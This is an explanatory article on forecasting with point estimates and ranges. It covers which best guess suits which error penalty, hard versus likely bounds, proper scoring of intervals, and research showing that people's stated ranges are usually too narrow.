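# Bounds and Point Estimates: Forecasting with Ranges and Scoring Them Honestly

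## What a best guess and a range each say

Forecasters can estimate an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation or the final cost of a bridge, with a single number or a range. Statisticians call the single number a point estimate, and most people call it a best guess. A range gives a lower and an upper value that the truth should fall between. A few ranges follow from limits the quantity cannot pass (a share of voters stays between 0% and 100%). Most ranges express a judgement about where the number will probably land, and the truth sometimes falls outside them.

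A best guess and a range both summarize a fuller belief. Someone whose best guess is 10,000 usually also thinks that 9,000 is quite possible and that ten million is not, and a range conveys some of that.

### A belief as a distribution

Statisticians describe such a belief as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every span of values the unknown number might take. Suppose an editor thinks a new novel has a 5% chance of selling fewer than 1,000 copies in its first three years, a 50% chance of selling fewer than 10,000, and a 95% chance of selling fewer than 100,000. Each of these sales figures is a quantile, meaning the value below which the quantity falls with a given probability. Her 5% quantile is 1,000 and her 95% quantile is 100,000. Her 50% quantile, 10,000, is also called the median.

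The editor's 90% range runs from 1,000 to 100,000 copies. It is a central range because it leaves the same probability, 5%, on either side. Its stated level is 90%, the probability she attaches to the range. Its width is 99,000 copies, though for a quantity this uncertain it is often more natural to say that the top is a hundred times the bottom.

Other kinds of range can have the same stated level. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, distinguish the central range from the shortest range that holds the required probability, and from a "modal" range, which has a fixed width and holds as much probability as possible. If the editor's belief follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, so that she thinks sales of twice the median are as likely as sales of half of it, then her shortest 90% range runs from about 33 copies to about 60,000. It is much narrower than the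 central range, but nearly all of the remaining 10% lies above it, so a reader who took its top for a 95% quantile would put the chance of higher sales at 5% when it is nearly 10%. From here on, "range" means a central range unless stated otherwise.

A single range either contains the true value or misses it, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether the stated confidence level was right. Over many ranges, we can measure the hit rate, which is the share that contain the true value. Ranges are calibrated when their hit rate matches their stated level. If an editor gives 90% ranges for the sales of a hundred novels, about ninety of the sales figures should fall inside them. If only sixty do, her ranges are too narrow for the confidence she claims.

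Calibration is not enough, since very wide ranges for some books can make up for very narrow ones for others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the forecaster's goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Professional forecasters seem to check their best guesses far more often than their distributions. The ECB (2024), the euro area's central bank, surveyed the institutions that supply it with economic forecasts. About two-thirds of respondents routinely evaluated the accuracy of their single-number forecasts, but only two respondents did the same for their probability distributions.

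### Which number is the best guess?

The editor's belief has at least three candidates for a best guess. On the natural-log scale her bell curve centres on ln 10,000. Its standard deviation, σ, is ln 10 divided by 1.645, or about 1.40, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The usual formulas for this kind of distribution then give:

- median: 10,000
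- mean, the probability-weighted average: 10,000 × e^(σ²/2), or about 26,600
- mode, the single most probable value: 10,000 × e^(−σ²), or about 1,400

The mean is high because a small chance of a runaway bestseller raises it. The editor thinks there is about a 76% chance that sales will fall below her mean. The mode is low because the probability below 10,000 copies is concentrated in a narrow range, while the probability above it is spread over hundreds of thousands of copies. She gives sales about a 7.5% chance of being within 500 copies of 1,400, and under a 3% chance of being within 500 copies of 10,000.

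Which of the three she should report as her best guess depends on how the person asking will penalise errors.

Absolute error is the distance between the guess and the outcome. If the editor raises her guess by one copy, her error shrinks by one if sales turn out higher than the guess and grows by one if they turn out lower. Raising the guess therefore reduces her expected error as long as sales are more likely to be above the guess than below it, which is true until she reaches the median. Her expected error is about 22,300 copies if she guesses the median, 10,000, and about 27,500 if she guesses the mean.

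Squared error gives large misses far more weight. The expected squared error of a guess is the variance of the distribution, which does not depend on the guess, plus the square of the distance between the guess and the mean. The editor therefore minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean, 26,600.

Percentage error, the miss divided by the true value, favors low guesses. A guess that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong, but a guess of 100,000 for a book that sells 1,000 is wrong by 9,900%. The editor's best guess under this score is about 1,400, which equals the mode for this family of distributions, though not for others. Dividing the miss by the guess instead favors high guesses and raises her best guess to about 71,000.

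| How the asker penalises errors | Answer with the lowest expected penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Median | 10,000 |
| Squared error | Mean | 26,600 |
| Miss as a share of the outcome | A value well below the median | 1,400 |
| Miss as a share of the guess | A value well above the median | 71,000 |
| All or nothing: within a small, fixed number of copies | Roughly the mode | 1,400 |
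| All or nothing: within a factor of two | Centre of the likeliest such span | 10,000 |

The last two rows differ only in what counts as close. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) mentions a proposal to judge predictions of patients' survival times by the factor-of-two rule, on the grounds that most people would accept a prediction of two months if the patient died after one to four months.

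Gneiting also ran a simulation to show how badly a mismatched penalty can misrank forecasters. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. One knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. The other two ignored all information. An optimist always answered 5, and a pessimist always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster won easily on squared error. The pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a lot on percentage error. When the error was divided by the guess instead of by the outcome, the optimist did best of the three. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge as the first but fitted each answer to the penalty in use. This forecaster matched the informed one on squared error and beat all three on every other measure, which shows that the informed forecaster had lost because of not being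 told which penalty to answer for, rather than from a lack of skill.

Businesses run into this more than academics do. In the most recent survey of forecasting practice that Gneiting collected, 44% of respondents used percentage error and 9% used squared error. A firm that rewards its planners for low percentage errors encourages them to guess low, intentionally or not.

Many people who ask for forecasts never name a penalty for errors. The ECB, for example, does not tell its forecasters which number to report. In its 2023 survey, 46% said their forecasts referred to the mean of their distribution (down from 75% in 2008), 23% to the mode and 20% to the median. Averaging their forecasts therefore mixes different quantities, and part of any change in the average over the years could come from forecasters switching from one quantity to another. This matters little when the distributions are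 close to symmetric, because the mean, median and mode are then nearly equal.

Gneiting proposes two remedies. The asker can announce the penalty in advance and let forecasters choose their best response, or can ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and score it with a penalty that suits it. Contests for forecasting software face the same choice. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live comparison of models that predict the next day's electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output in European markets. It ranks models by absolute error, so a model that reports the mean of a lopsided distribution tends to score worse than an equally well-informed model that reports the median.

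A penalty matches a question if it is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they actually believe. Squared error is proper for a mean, absolute error for a median, and the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, for a central range.

### What a lone number hides

Suppose a second editor has also read the novel and says 10,000. He has published the author's last six books, which each sold about that many copies, and his 90% central range is 8,000 to 12,500. His mean, median and mode all lie between 9,800 and 10,100, so it hardly matters which one he reports. If the two editors gave only their medians, their answers would be identical.

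The two editors should order different print runs. Suppose that each copy the publisher fails to supply costs it three times as much as each copy left in the warehouse, and that there will be no second printing. The print run with the lowest expected cost is then the 75% quantile of the sales forecast. The reasoning is the same as for the median, except that the expected costs of the two errors now balance where sales are one-third as likely to be higher as lower. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software library for evaluating forecasts, describes the general version, the quantile score. It penalizes overshoots and undershoots at different rates, and so rewards an honest report of whichever quantile those rates imply. The 75% quantile is about 25,700 copies for the first editor and 11,000 for the second. The first editor also thinks there is a 31% chance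 that sales will pass 20,000, a possibility the second can ignore.

Nobody could work out either print run from the number 10,000. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), a paper on the output of large pretrained forecasting models, classifies the loss of information as complete when a forecaster reduces a set of simulated futures to one number per period, because this removes both the uncertainty in each period and the links between periods.

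In April 2026, with war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, the Bank of England replaced its usual single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% in the two milder scenarios and at over 6% in the third, where energy prices stay high for a long time. A compromise figure of 4.5% would have matched none of them. It would also have hidden a difference that mattered for policy, because simple rules for setting interest rates implied a materially higher path in the third scenario than markets were expecting. Scenarios alone are still less informative than a range with a stated level, because they don't show how likely each one is.

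### When one number is enough

A single number is quick to say, easy to remember and easy to compare with what happened. Gneiting thinks that forecasts should ideally be distributions, but accepts that many situations call for one number, for reasons that include decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. For example, a publisher may use a distribution to decide how many copies to print, but once it has settled on the 75% quantile, the printer needs only that number.

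Some decisions need only one feature of the belief. Budgets are a common example. They need only the mean, because a budget is a sum and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If a publisher brings out fifty novels and the first editor's belief applies to each, expected total sales are fifty times 26,600, or about 1.33 million copies, whether or not the books' sales are correlated. Adding the fifty medians gives only 500,000, because the total depends heavily on the few books that sell far more than their median.

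The gap is smaller for milder distributions but remains. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on sales forecasting, considers two unrelated products whose demand follows the same moderately skewed distribution. The mean is 2 for each product and 4 for the pair. The median is 1.678 for each, which sums to 3.356, but the median of their combined demand is 3.672. The mismatch is much worse for the forecasts that minimize expected percentage error, which are 0.693 for each product, or 1.386 in total, and 2.674 for the combined demand. A manager who wants product forecasts that add up to the company forecast should therefore ask for means and score them by squared error.

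## Hard bounds and likely bounds

The first editor's range of 1,000 to 100,000 copies leaves a 10% chance that sales will fall outside it, but some limits are certain. If the publisher prints 25,700 copies and never reprints, the novel cannot sell more than that many printed copies.

The print run is a hard bound, a limit that the quantity cannot pass because of logic, physics, definitions or existing data. Likely bounds are a lower and an upper limit, and the forecaster states a probability below 100% that the quantity will fall between them. A single outcome beyond a hard bound proves the bound wrong, but a single outcome outside a 90% range is only weak evidence against the range.

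The phrase "lowest realistic value" fits neither definition, because it leaves room for lower values without giving their probability. The editor's 10% quantile is about 1,660 copies and her 1% quantile is about 385, and she could reasonably give either as the lowest realistic figure. Asking for a lowest and a highest plausible value before a best guess creates the same problem unless the question specifies a probability level. Even specifying a level may not be enough. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, describes software developers whose ranges for how long tasks would take were equally wide whether researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

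### A percentage, a count, a date and a price

Some percentages can exceed 100%, unlike a share of voters. A firm's sales can grow by 300% in a year, though they cannot fall by more than 100%.

Counts cannot go below zero, and a total that can only grow cannot go below its current value. If the novel has sold 6,200 copies after one year, its three-year total will be at least 6,200, provided that "sold" means bought by readers. Bookshops often return unsold copies, so a total based on net shipments to shops can shrink.

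The opening date of an unfinished bridge has a hard lower bound of today, but it has no hard upper bound because the builders may abandon the bridge. The likely upper bound may not be a date either. If a forecaster sees an 8% chance that the bridge never opens, their 95% quantile, which is the upper end of the 90% central range, is "never".

On April 20, 2020, the main US crude oil contract for May delivery settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, because traders with nowhere to store the oil paid others to take it. Many people would once have called zero a hard floor for the price of oil, but that floor assumed that owners can always dispose of unwanted goods for free. This is why it helps to write down the assumption behind a hard bound along with the number.

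### Where hard bounds come from

Besides definitions, hard bounds usually come from conservation laws, capacity limits and subtotals. A smelter cannot produce more than two tonnes of copper from 100 tonnes of ore containing 2% copper. A power station with a maximum output of 500 megawatts cannot generate more than 12,000 megawatt-hours in a day. If a candidate has 31,000 votes and officials have 10,000 valid ballots left to count, the candidate's final total must be between 31,000 and 41,000, unless a recount changes the votes already counted.

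The economist Charles Manski applied the same reasoning to missing data in 1989. Suppose a pollster surveys 100 people, 80 reply, and 48 of those say yes. The share of all 100 who would say yes is

Suppose 80% of the people surveyed reply, and 60% of those who reply say yes. If s is the share of non-repliers who would say yes, then the share of everyone surveyed who would say yes is 0.60 × 0.80 + s × 0.20.

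Only s is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1, so the true share is between 48% and 68%. The width of this range equals the non-reply rate, so surveying 100,000 people with the same reply rate would still leave a gap of 20 points. These bounds are hard for the people surveyed, but if the pollster wants to generalize to a whole town, sampling error makes both ends uncertain. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that analysts can still find bounds when replies are missing, but usually need untestable assumptions to get a single answer.

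Most pollsters would report 60%, the share among those who replied. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends the midpoint of the bounds, here 58%, when the pollster knows nothing about the non-repliers. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 10 points, while 60% could be wrong by 12. The midpoint is a cautious choice, and 60% is the better answer if non-repliers resemble repliers.

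The statistician William Cochran had considered worst-case bounds by 1953 but dropped them because they were often too wide to be useful. They can be very wide for modern polls. Dominitz and Manski examined a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. With no assumption about everyone else, Trump's true share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%.

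Assumptions about non-respondents reduce the uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski measure it by the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which would be 1.3 points if sampling were the only problem. With no assumption about non-respondents, it is 49.3 points. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents prefer Trump, it falls to 19.7 points. If their support for Trump is zero to ten points lower than respondents', the estimate becomes 49.5% and the uncertainty 5.1 points. This last assumption gives a pollster a much more useful answer, but the answer depends almost entirely on a claim about people who did not respond to the poll.

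Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem early in the pandemic. By April 6, 2020, only about 1.2% of Italians had taken a test, so worst-case bounds on the share ever infected were nearly 99 points apart. They then made three further assumptions:

- Positive tests were always right.
- Between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had in fact caught the virus.
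- Untested people were no more likely to have caught it than tested people, since most people got a test because of symptoms or contact with a case.

These put the infection rate between 0.3% and 51%. Anyone infected by March still counts as having been infected by April, so a lower bound for one date also holds for every later date, and an upper bound holds for every earlier one. This additional constraint requires no assumption about testing.

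A lower bound on infections gives an upper bound on the death rate per infection, because deaths are divided by infections. Italy had more infections than the official count, so its death rate per infection was lower than the 12.5% among confirmed cases. Manski and Molinari put it between 0.1% and 8.6%. They also assumed that nobody could catch the virus twice, so a town of 10,000 people could have at most 10,000 infections. That limit no longer held once people were reinfected, but the share of people ever infected still cannot exceed 100%.

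### Multiplying bounds

Suppose someone wants to know the weight of the coffee cups that workers in an office district throw away each day. There are 5,000 to 20,000 workers, each worker discards 0.5 to 2 cups, and each cup weighs 5 to 20 grams. The top of each range is four times the bottom. If all six limits are hard, the total lies between 12.5 and 800 kilograms, and the top is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the bottom. These bounds hold whether or not the three factors are related.

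If the limits are 90% likely bounds, multiplying the ends exaggerates the uncertainty. The total is unlikely to be as low as 12.5 kilograms, because all three factors would have to be very low, or one of them extraordinarily low. Suppose the factors are independent and each follows a normal curve on a log scale. Multiplication becomes addition on that scale, and the variances add, so with three equally uncertain factors the total's range is √3 times as wide as one factor's, not three times. The top of the total's 90% range is therefore 4^√3, or about 11, times the bottom, which gives 30 to 332 kilograms. The range from 12.5 to 800 kilograms has about a 99.6% chance of containing the total.

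Whether the two figures are independent matters a lot. If the number of workers and their coffee habits both came from the same old survey, one mistake in it could make both figures too high or both too low.

| What the three ranges are | Range for the total | Chance of containing the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bounds | 12.5 to 800 kg | 100% |
| 90% bounds, normal on a log scale, independent | 30 to 332 kg | 90% |
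| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logs | 18 to 546 kg | 90% |
| The same, but perfectly correlated | 12.5 to 800 kg | 90% |
| 90% bounds, nothing else known | 12.5 to 800 kg | At least 70% |

The last row follows from adding up the chances of a miss. Each factor has a 10% chance of falling outside its range, so the chance that at least one does is no more than 30%.

Hard and likely bounds also combine differently. If two sets of hard bounds apply to the same quantity, the truth must lie in their overlap, so the forecaster can keep the higher floor and the lower ceiling. But the overlap of two 90% ranges drawn from a single belief may hold only 80% of the probability.

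### When the geometric mean is a good guess

The geometric mean of two bounds is the square root of their product. For the editor's range it is √(1,000 × 100,000) = 10,000 copies. This is also her median, because her belief is symmetric on a log scale and her range leaves equal probability above and below it. She sees only a 12% chance of selling more than the ordinary midpoint of 50,500 copies.

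When the bounds are hard, the geometric mean can also be justified without assuming a distribution. For the coffee cups, the geometric mean of 12.5 and 800 kilograms is 100 kilograms. That guess can be wrong by at most a factor of eight, and any other guess could be wrong by more. The geometric mean therefore minimizes the worst error measured as a ratio, just as Manski's midpoint minimizes the worst error measured as a difference.

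The geometric mean gives a bad estimate when the lower bound is close to zero. If the editor had cautiously set her lower bound at 10 copies instead of 1,000, the geometric mean would have dropped from 10,000 to 1,000. If the lower bound is zero, the best guess is zero, whatever the upper bound is.

It also works poorly for shares, which should add up to 100%. For the worst-case bounds in the Trump–Biden poll, it gives Trump about 9% of the two-candidate vote and Biden about 8%, a total of about 17%, while the midpoints add up to 100%.

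Mixing a hard bound with a likely bound can also make their geometric mean a poor estimate of the median. After a year, the novel's hard floor is 6,200 copies, and the editor's 95% quantile might now be 40,000. The geometric mean is about 15,700, but if she expects sales to nearly stop, her median could easily be 8,000. Even when the geometric mean does match the median, a budget should still be based on the mean.

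### Open and closed limits on forecasting platforms

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people answer numerical questions by giving a probability distribution over a range the question writer chooses. The writer can make each end of the range open or closed. Forecasters can put probability beyond an open end but not beyond a closed one, so a closed end acts as a hard bound.

Metaculus introduced open ends in *Numerical question updates*, using the example of a question about supersonic passenger transport whose range stopped at 2030. With an open upper end, all later dates earn the same points and can count as "never". Metaculus predicted that open upper ends would be common for date questions and open lower ends very rare, which fits the example of the unfinished bridge.

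Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to choose the narrowest range that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside, and to leave an end open if there is even a small chance of a value beyond it. Wrongly closing an end is a serious mistake because forecasters can't assign any probability to values beyond it.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site scores an outcome beyond either end of the range like the answer to a yes/no question, using only the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end. The underlying log score is the natural logarithm of that probability. If the range ends in 2030, someone who gave a 5% chance to later dates gets ln 0.05, about −3.0, whether the event happens in 2031 or 2080.

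### Does a bare interval imply a distribution?

Experts often answer "between 1 and 3" without giving a confidence level or a best guess. A probabilistic reading spreads probability evenly across the interval and puts none outside it. Possibility theory assumes less. It grades each value from 0, meaning the expert has ruled it out, to 1, meaning nothing the expert said counts against it. Every value inside the interval gets a 1, however wide the interval is, because the grades do not have to add up to a fixed total.

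The choice matters when analysts combine several experts' ranges. *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?* (Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer, 2025) gives an example in which three experts provide the intervals 1 to 3, 1 to 4, and 3.5 to 4.5. Averaging the probability densities makes 4.25 more likely than 2, because the narrowest interval has the highest density. Averaging the possibility grades favors 2, because two of the intervals include it and only one includes 4.25.

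They then compared the methods on real answers. Ten students, standing in for experts, gave intervals for nine percentages describing a manual waste-sorting system, such as the purity of its output. Narrower intervals tended to have more accurate midpoints for only about half of the quantities. The stronger this relationship was, the better the probabilistic method performed relative to the possibilistic one, with a correlation of 0.73.

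This is weak evidence for choosing between the theories, partly because it rests on nine data points and partly because of how the methods were compared. The researchers judged each method by the mean of its combined curve. For the probabilistic method, this is the plain average of the experts' midpoints, 2.83 in the three-expert example. For the possibilistic method, it is an average that gives wider intervals more weight, 2.58 in the example. A method that gives wider intervals more weight tends to do worse when the narrower ones are more accurate, so much of the correlation comes from how the means are calculated.

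Jean Baccou, who refereed the paper, objected that the choice should depend on how much information the expert gave, rather than on how width and accuracy are related. *Forecast of environment systems using expert judgements* (Rohmer and Chojnacki, 2021), an earlier comparison, covered many more datasets. Kenyeres and colleagues report that it found no significant difference in average performance.

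Baccou's point seems right. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, notes that even a range with a stated probability doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. It adds that such partial answers are easier for experts but severely limit later calculations. An analyst who needs a distribution can ask for more quantiles instead of assuming that all values in the range are equally likely.

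### Ranges for a probability

A forecaster who says that between 20% and 40% of a town's bridges will need repairs is giving a range for a quantity. If inspectors later find that the share was 31%, it fell inside the range. But if the forecaster says that one particular bridge is 20% to 40% likely to need repairs, the range is for a probability. The bridge will either need repairs or not, and neither outcome falls inside or outside that range.

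EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* defines a probability range as one that the expert judges would contain the probability if there were more time to specify it precisely. A range for a probability can be combined with a range for a quantity, as in the guidance's example of a less than 10% probability that average exposure to a substance exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

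EFSA offers experts a scale of probability ranges, including 5–10% ("very unlikely") and 10–33% ("unlikely"). In *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, an assessment of methods for processing animal by-products, experts judged 52 cases using either these ranges or their own.

Scoring these answers by applying the Brier score to the midpoint of the chosen range can reward a dishonest answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The midpoints of the two EFSA ranges are 7.5% and 21.5%. An expert who believes the probability is 12% should choose "unlikely", but "very unlikely" has the better expected score because 12% is closer to 7.5%. Mitchell and Ferro prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that midpoint scoring is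 proper only if all the available ranges are equally wide.

They also derive a simple replacement, which scores a range from a to b as (1 − a)(1 − b) if the event happens and ab if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20–40% gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the event happens and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 otherwise. Under this rule, the expert who believes 12% does best by answering 10–33%.

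Mitchell and Ferro tested how much the flaw matters by simulating forecasters who choose whichever range has the best expected score under midpoint scoring. They used real rain forecasts from the British and Australian weather services and the unequal ranges those services publish. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, 5% of the published ranges at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% at Perth Airport would have differed from the honest answer. At Perth these forecasts were too extreme, with low probabilities understated and high ones overstated. Measured skill hardly changed, so someone looking only at the scores would probably not have noticed.

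The replacement rule works because the forecaster has a precise probability in mind and must pick from a fixed set of ranges that do not overlap. It fails if forecasters can choose their own limits, since anyone who answers "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score of zero whatever happens. It also doesn't settle how to score a vague belief, because each probability within the range implies a different expected score. A forecaster can avoid both problems by giving a single probability, such as 30%, which the ordinary Brier score can handle, and saying how far another day's work might move it.

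## Why people's ranges are usually too narrow

Most people who give 90% ranges miss the true value far more than one time in ten. When experimenters ask for 90% ranges for facts such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the right answer, according to Moore and Healy. They call this overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to other people. Someone who knows they are bad at geography is still overprecise if their range for the Nile's length is too narrow given how little they know.

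### The evidence since 1969

The finding goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. Their participants were students, mostly from Harvard Business School, who knew the basics of decision analysis. The students gave quantiles for ten quantities, such as total US egg production. Everyone in the first experiment gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles plus two extreme limits, and the definition of the extremes varied between four subgroups. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, list how often the truth fell outside the extremes:

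| Limits requested | Share of truths that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Not specified | 38% |

The truth lay outside the stated minimum and maximum possible values almost half the time, though these are supposed to be hard bounds. Students who gave 99.8% ranges missed nearly as often as those who gave 98% ranges.

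The 50% ranges were also too narrow, containing only 33% of the true values in two later groups of students. Alpert and Raiffa then showed these students their results and urged them to spread out their extreme quantiles. On ten new questions, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the 2% expected.

With only ten questions, a few misleading ones can lower everyone's hit rate. Two of the ten concerned proportions within the group of students, such as how many preferred Scotch to bourbon. On questions of that kind, the 50% ranges contained the true value 58% of the time. But the main result held with a larger set of questions. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy asked 37 graduate students about 55 quantities, and 47% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges. They had told the students to check that their 50% ranges captured half of the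 probability, and most students who did so narrowed the range.

Giving people relevant data did not fix the problem either. In a 1973 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues call particularly discouraging, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, including the US consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them. The truth fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as the ends of their ranges.

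Professionals also give ranges that are too narrow in their own fields, as do language models in tests. *Managerial miscalibration* covers ten years in which company executives made more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns. The market's return fell inside their 80% ranges only 36% of the time. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because executives who forecast the same period all face the same return, so one crash can produce hundreds of misses. The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but their ranges still did worst at those times. Executives who gave overly narrow ranges for the market tended to do so for their own firms too.

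### When ranges are wide enough

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature and missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. They had years of practice at stating probabilities, and the next day's temperature is fairly predictable, so it is hard to tell which helped. But in a study of 28 weather forecasters who looked up to five days ahead, only half of the outcomes fell in a range that should have held 72% of them.

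Fordham University's *How Over Confident Are Financial Analysts* describes how the psychologist David Budescu and his team studied more than 200,000 forecasts of company earnings and found strong and persistent overconfidence. Budescu points out that earnings depend on more factors than the weather over the next three days does, and are much less predictable. Unpredictability alone does not explain narrow ranges, since a forecaster who recognizes it can give a wider range.

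The width of people's ranges seems to depend on how well they know the subject. Pitz (1974) asked people for two values that would divide the possible answers to a question into three equally likely ranges. The middle range should contain the true answer a third of the time. It did so for 23% of questions about the populations of countries, 27% of those about the heights of famous buildings, and 47% of those about the ages of famous people. The ranges were therefore too wide on the last topic, which Pitz expected people to know best.

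Whether people's ranges are too narrow also depends on the stated confidence level. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors’ Probability Judgments*, asked for 50%, 70% and 90% ranges for the future prices of randomly chosen stocks. The 90% ranges were too narrow, the 70% ranges about right and the 50% ranges too wide. This pattern occurs when people change the width too little between levels. Under a normal curve, a 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range. Someone who gave the same range at every level, with a width that was right for 70%, would look overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%. The software developers whose ranges were equally wide at 50%, 75% and 90% are an extreme case. Budescu and Du's participants were much better calibrated, and most of their errors were slight.

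*Wide of the Mark* tested people's beliefs about chance events drawn from known probability distributions and found that they overstated the uncertainty, giving distributions that were too wide. A general habit of drawing narrow ranges is therefore unlikely to explain overprecision. A more likely explanation is that people overrate the accuracy of what they know or remember.

### One range or two limits

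The wording of the question has a large effect on the range people give. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested two ways of asking for an 80% range. In one, people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the other, they separately gave a value they were 90% sure was below the answer and a value they were 90% sure was above it. These two values also form an 80% range, because each leaves a 10% chance of a miss.

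When people gave a single range, it contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. Both figures are far below 80%, but the gap between them is evidence against the idea that people simply report a range they already have in mind, because then the format would make no difference. Separate questions may help because they prompt people to think first about why the number could be low and then about why it could be high.

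Soll and Klayman also found large differences in overconfidence among domains and between men and women. People were much less overconfident when they instead chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were.

An earlier experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) found an even larger effect of format. Some participants gave quantiles for 20 quantities. Others received five values for each quantity and gave the probability that the truth exceeded each one, for example that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The truth fell outside the 98% range 34% of the time for people who gave quantiles and 5% of the time for those who gave probabilities. Seeing the five values may have helped the second group, since they could infer which answers the experimenters considered possible.

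Budescu and Du, however, had participants both state probabilities and give ranges for the same stocks. When the researchers measured miscalibration the same way for both formats, they found no evidence that either was worse. Any explanation of overprecision therefore has to allow for a format effect that is large in some settings and absent in others.

### Anchoring on a best guess

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered an explanation that is still popular. When people need a range, they start with a best guess, which acts as an anchor. They move down from it to set the lower limit and up to set the upper one, but the guess still influences them, so they stop too soon and both limits end up too close to it.

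If anchoring makes ranges too narrow, people who state a best guess first should give narrower ranges than people who don't. Several experiments found wider ranges instead, including those by Block and Harper (1991) and those in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011). A few others support the prediction. A defender of anchoring could reply that everyone forms a silent guess anyway, but then stating the guess should make no difference, and it is still unclear why it would widen the ranges.

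Anchoring should also affect answers to questions that supply a value and ask for a probability. The natural starting point is 50%, because people are initially unsure whether the truth is higher or lower. If they adjust too little, their probabilities will be too moderate and the distribution these imply will be too wide. Tversky and Kahneman reported data that fit this prediction, but Pitz found overconfidence with this kind of question. The results of Seaver and colleagues fell in between. The middle 50% of their participants' implied distributions was slightly too wide, containing 57% of the truths, while the 98% ranges were still a little too narrow.

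Anchoring may well contribute to some narrow ranges. As a general explanation it does poorly, because its most direct prediction so often fails.

### Noise without bias

Hit rates can fall below the stated level even when people choose the right width on average. Suppose someone is estimating the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, one of Soll and Klayman's questions. Her errors on such dates follow a normal curve and are large enough that her 80% range should be 40 years wide. If she makes the range ten years too narrow, the chance that it contains the true year drops by 14 points, to 66%, whereas making it ten years too wide raises the chance by only 9 points, to 89%. The loss is larger because years near the centre of the curve are more likely than years further out.

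If she makes each of these errors half the time, her hit rate will be about 78%. An observer who looked only at her hit rate would call her overconfident, though her ranges are the right width on average.

Noise of this size lowers the hit rate by only two points. Larger variation would lower it more, but even if she alternated between ranges of zero width and ranges of 80 years, her ranges would still contain the true value about half the time. Symmetric noise in the widths therefore cannot explain a hit rate of 39%. Lopsided noise could, if people gave many very narrow ranges and a few very wide ones.

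Soll and Klayman separated noise from bias by comparing the error that people's ranges imply with the error people actually make. Under a normal curve, an 80% range of 40 years implies that the middle of the range misses the truth by about 12.5 years on average. The implied miss is proportional to the width, so a 30-year range implies 9.3 years and a 50-year range implies 15.6, which average to the same 12.5. If ranges are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, those errors therefore cancel in the average implied miss, but not in the hit rate.

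A simple test is to divide the average expected error by the average actual error over many questions. If noise is the only problem, the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio well below 1 means the ranges are too narrow on average. For example, if the average expected error is 12.5 years and the average actual error is 31 years, the ratio is about 0.4, and the ranges should have been about two and a half times as wide.

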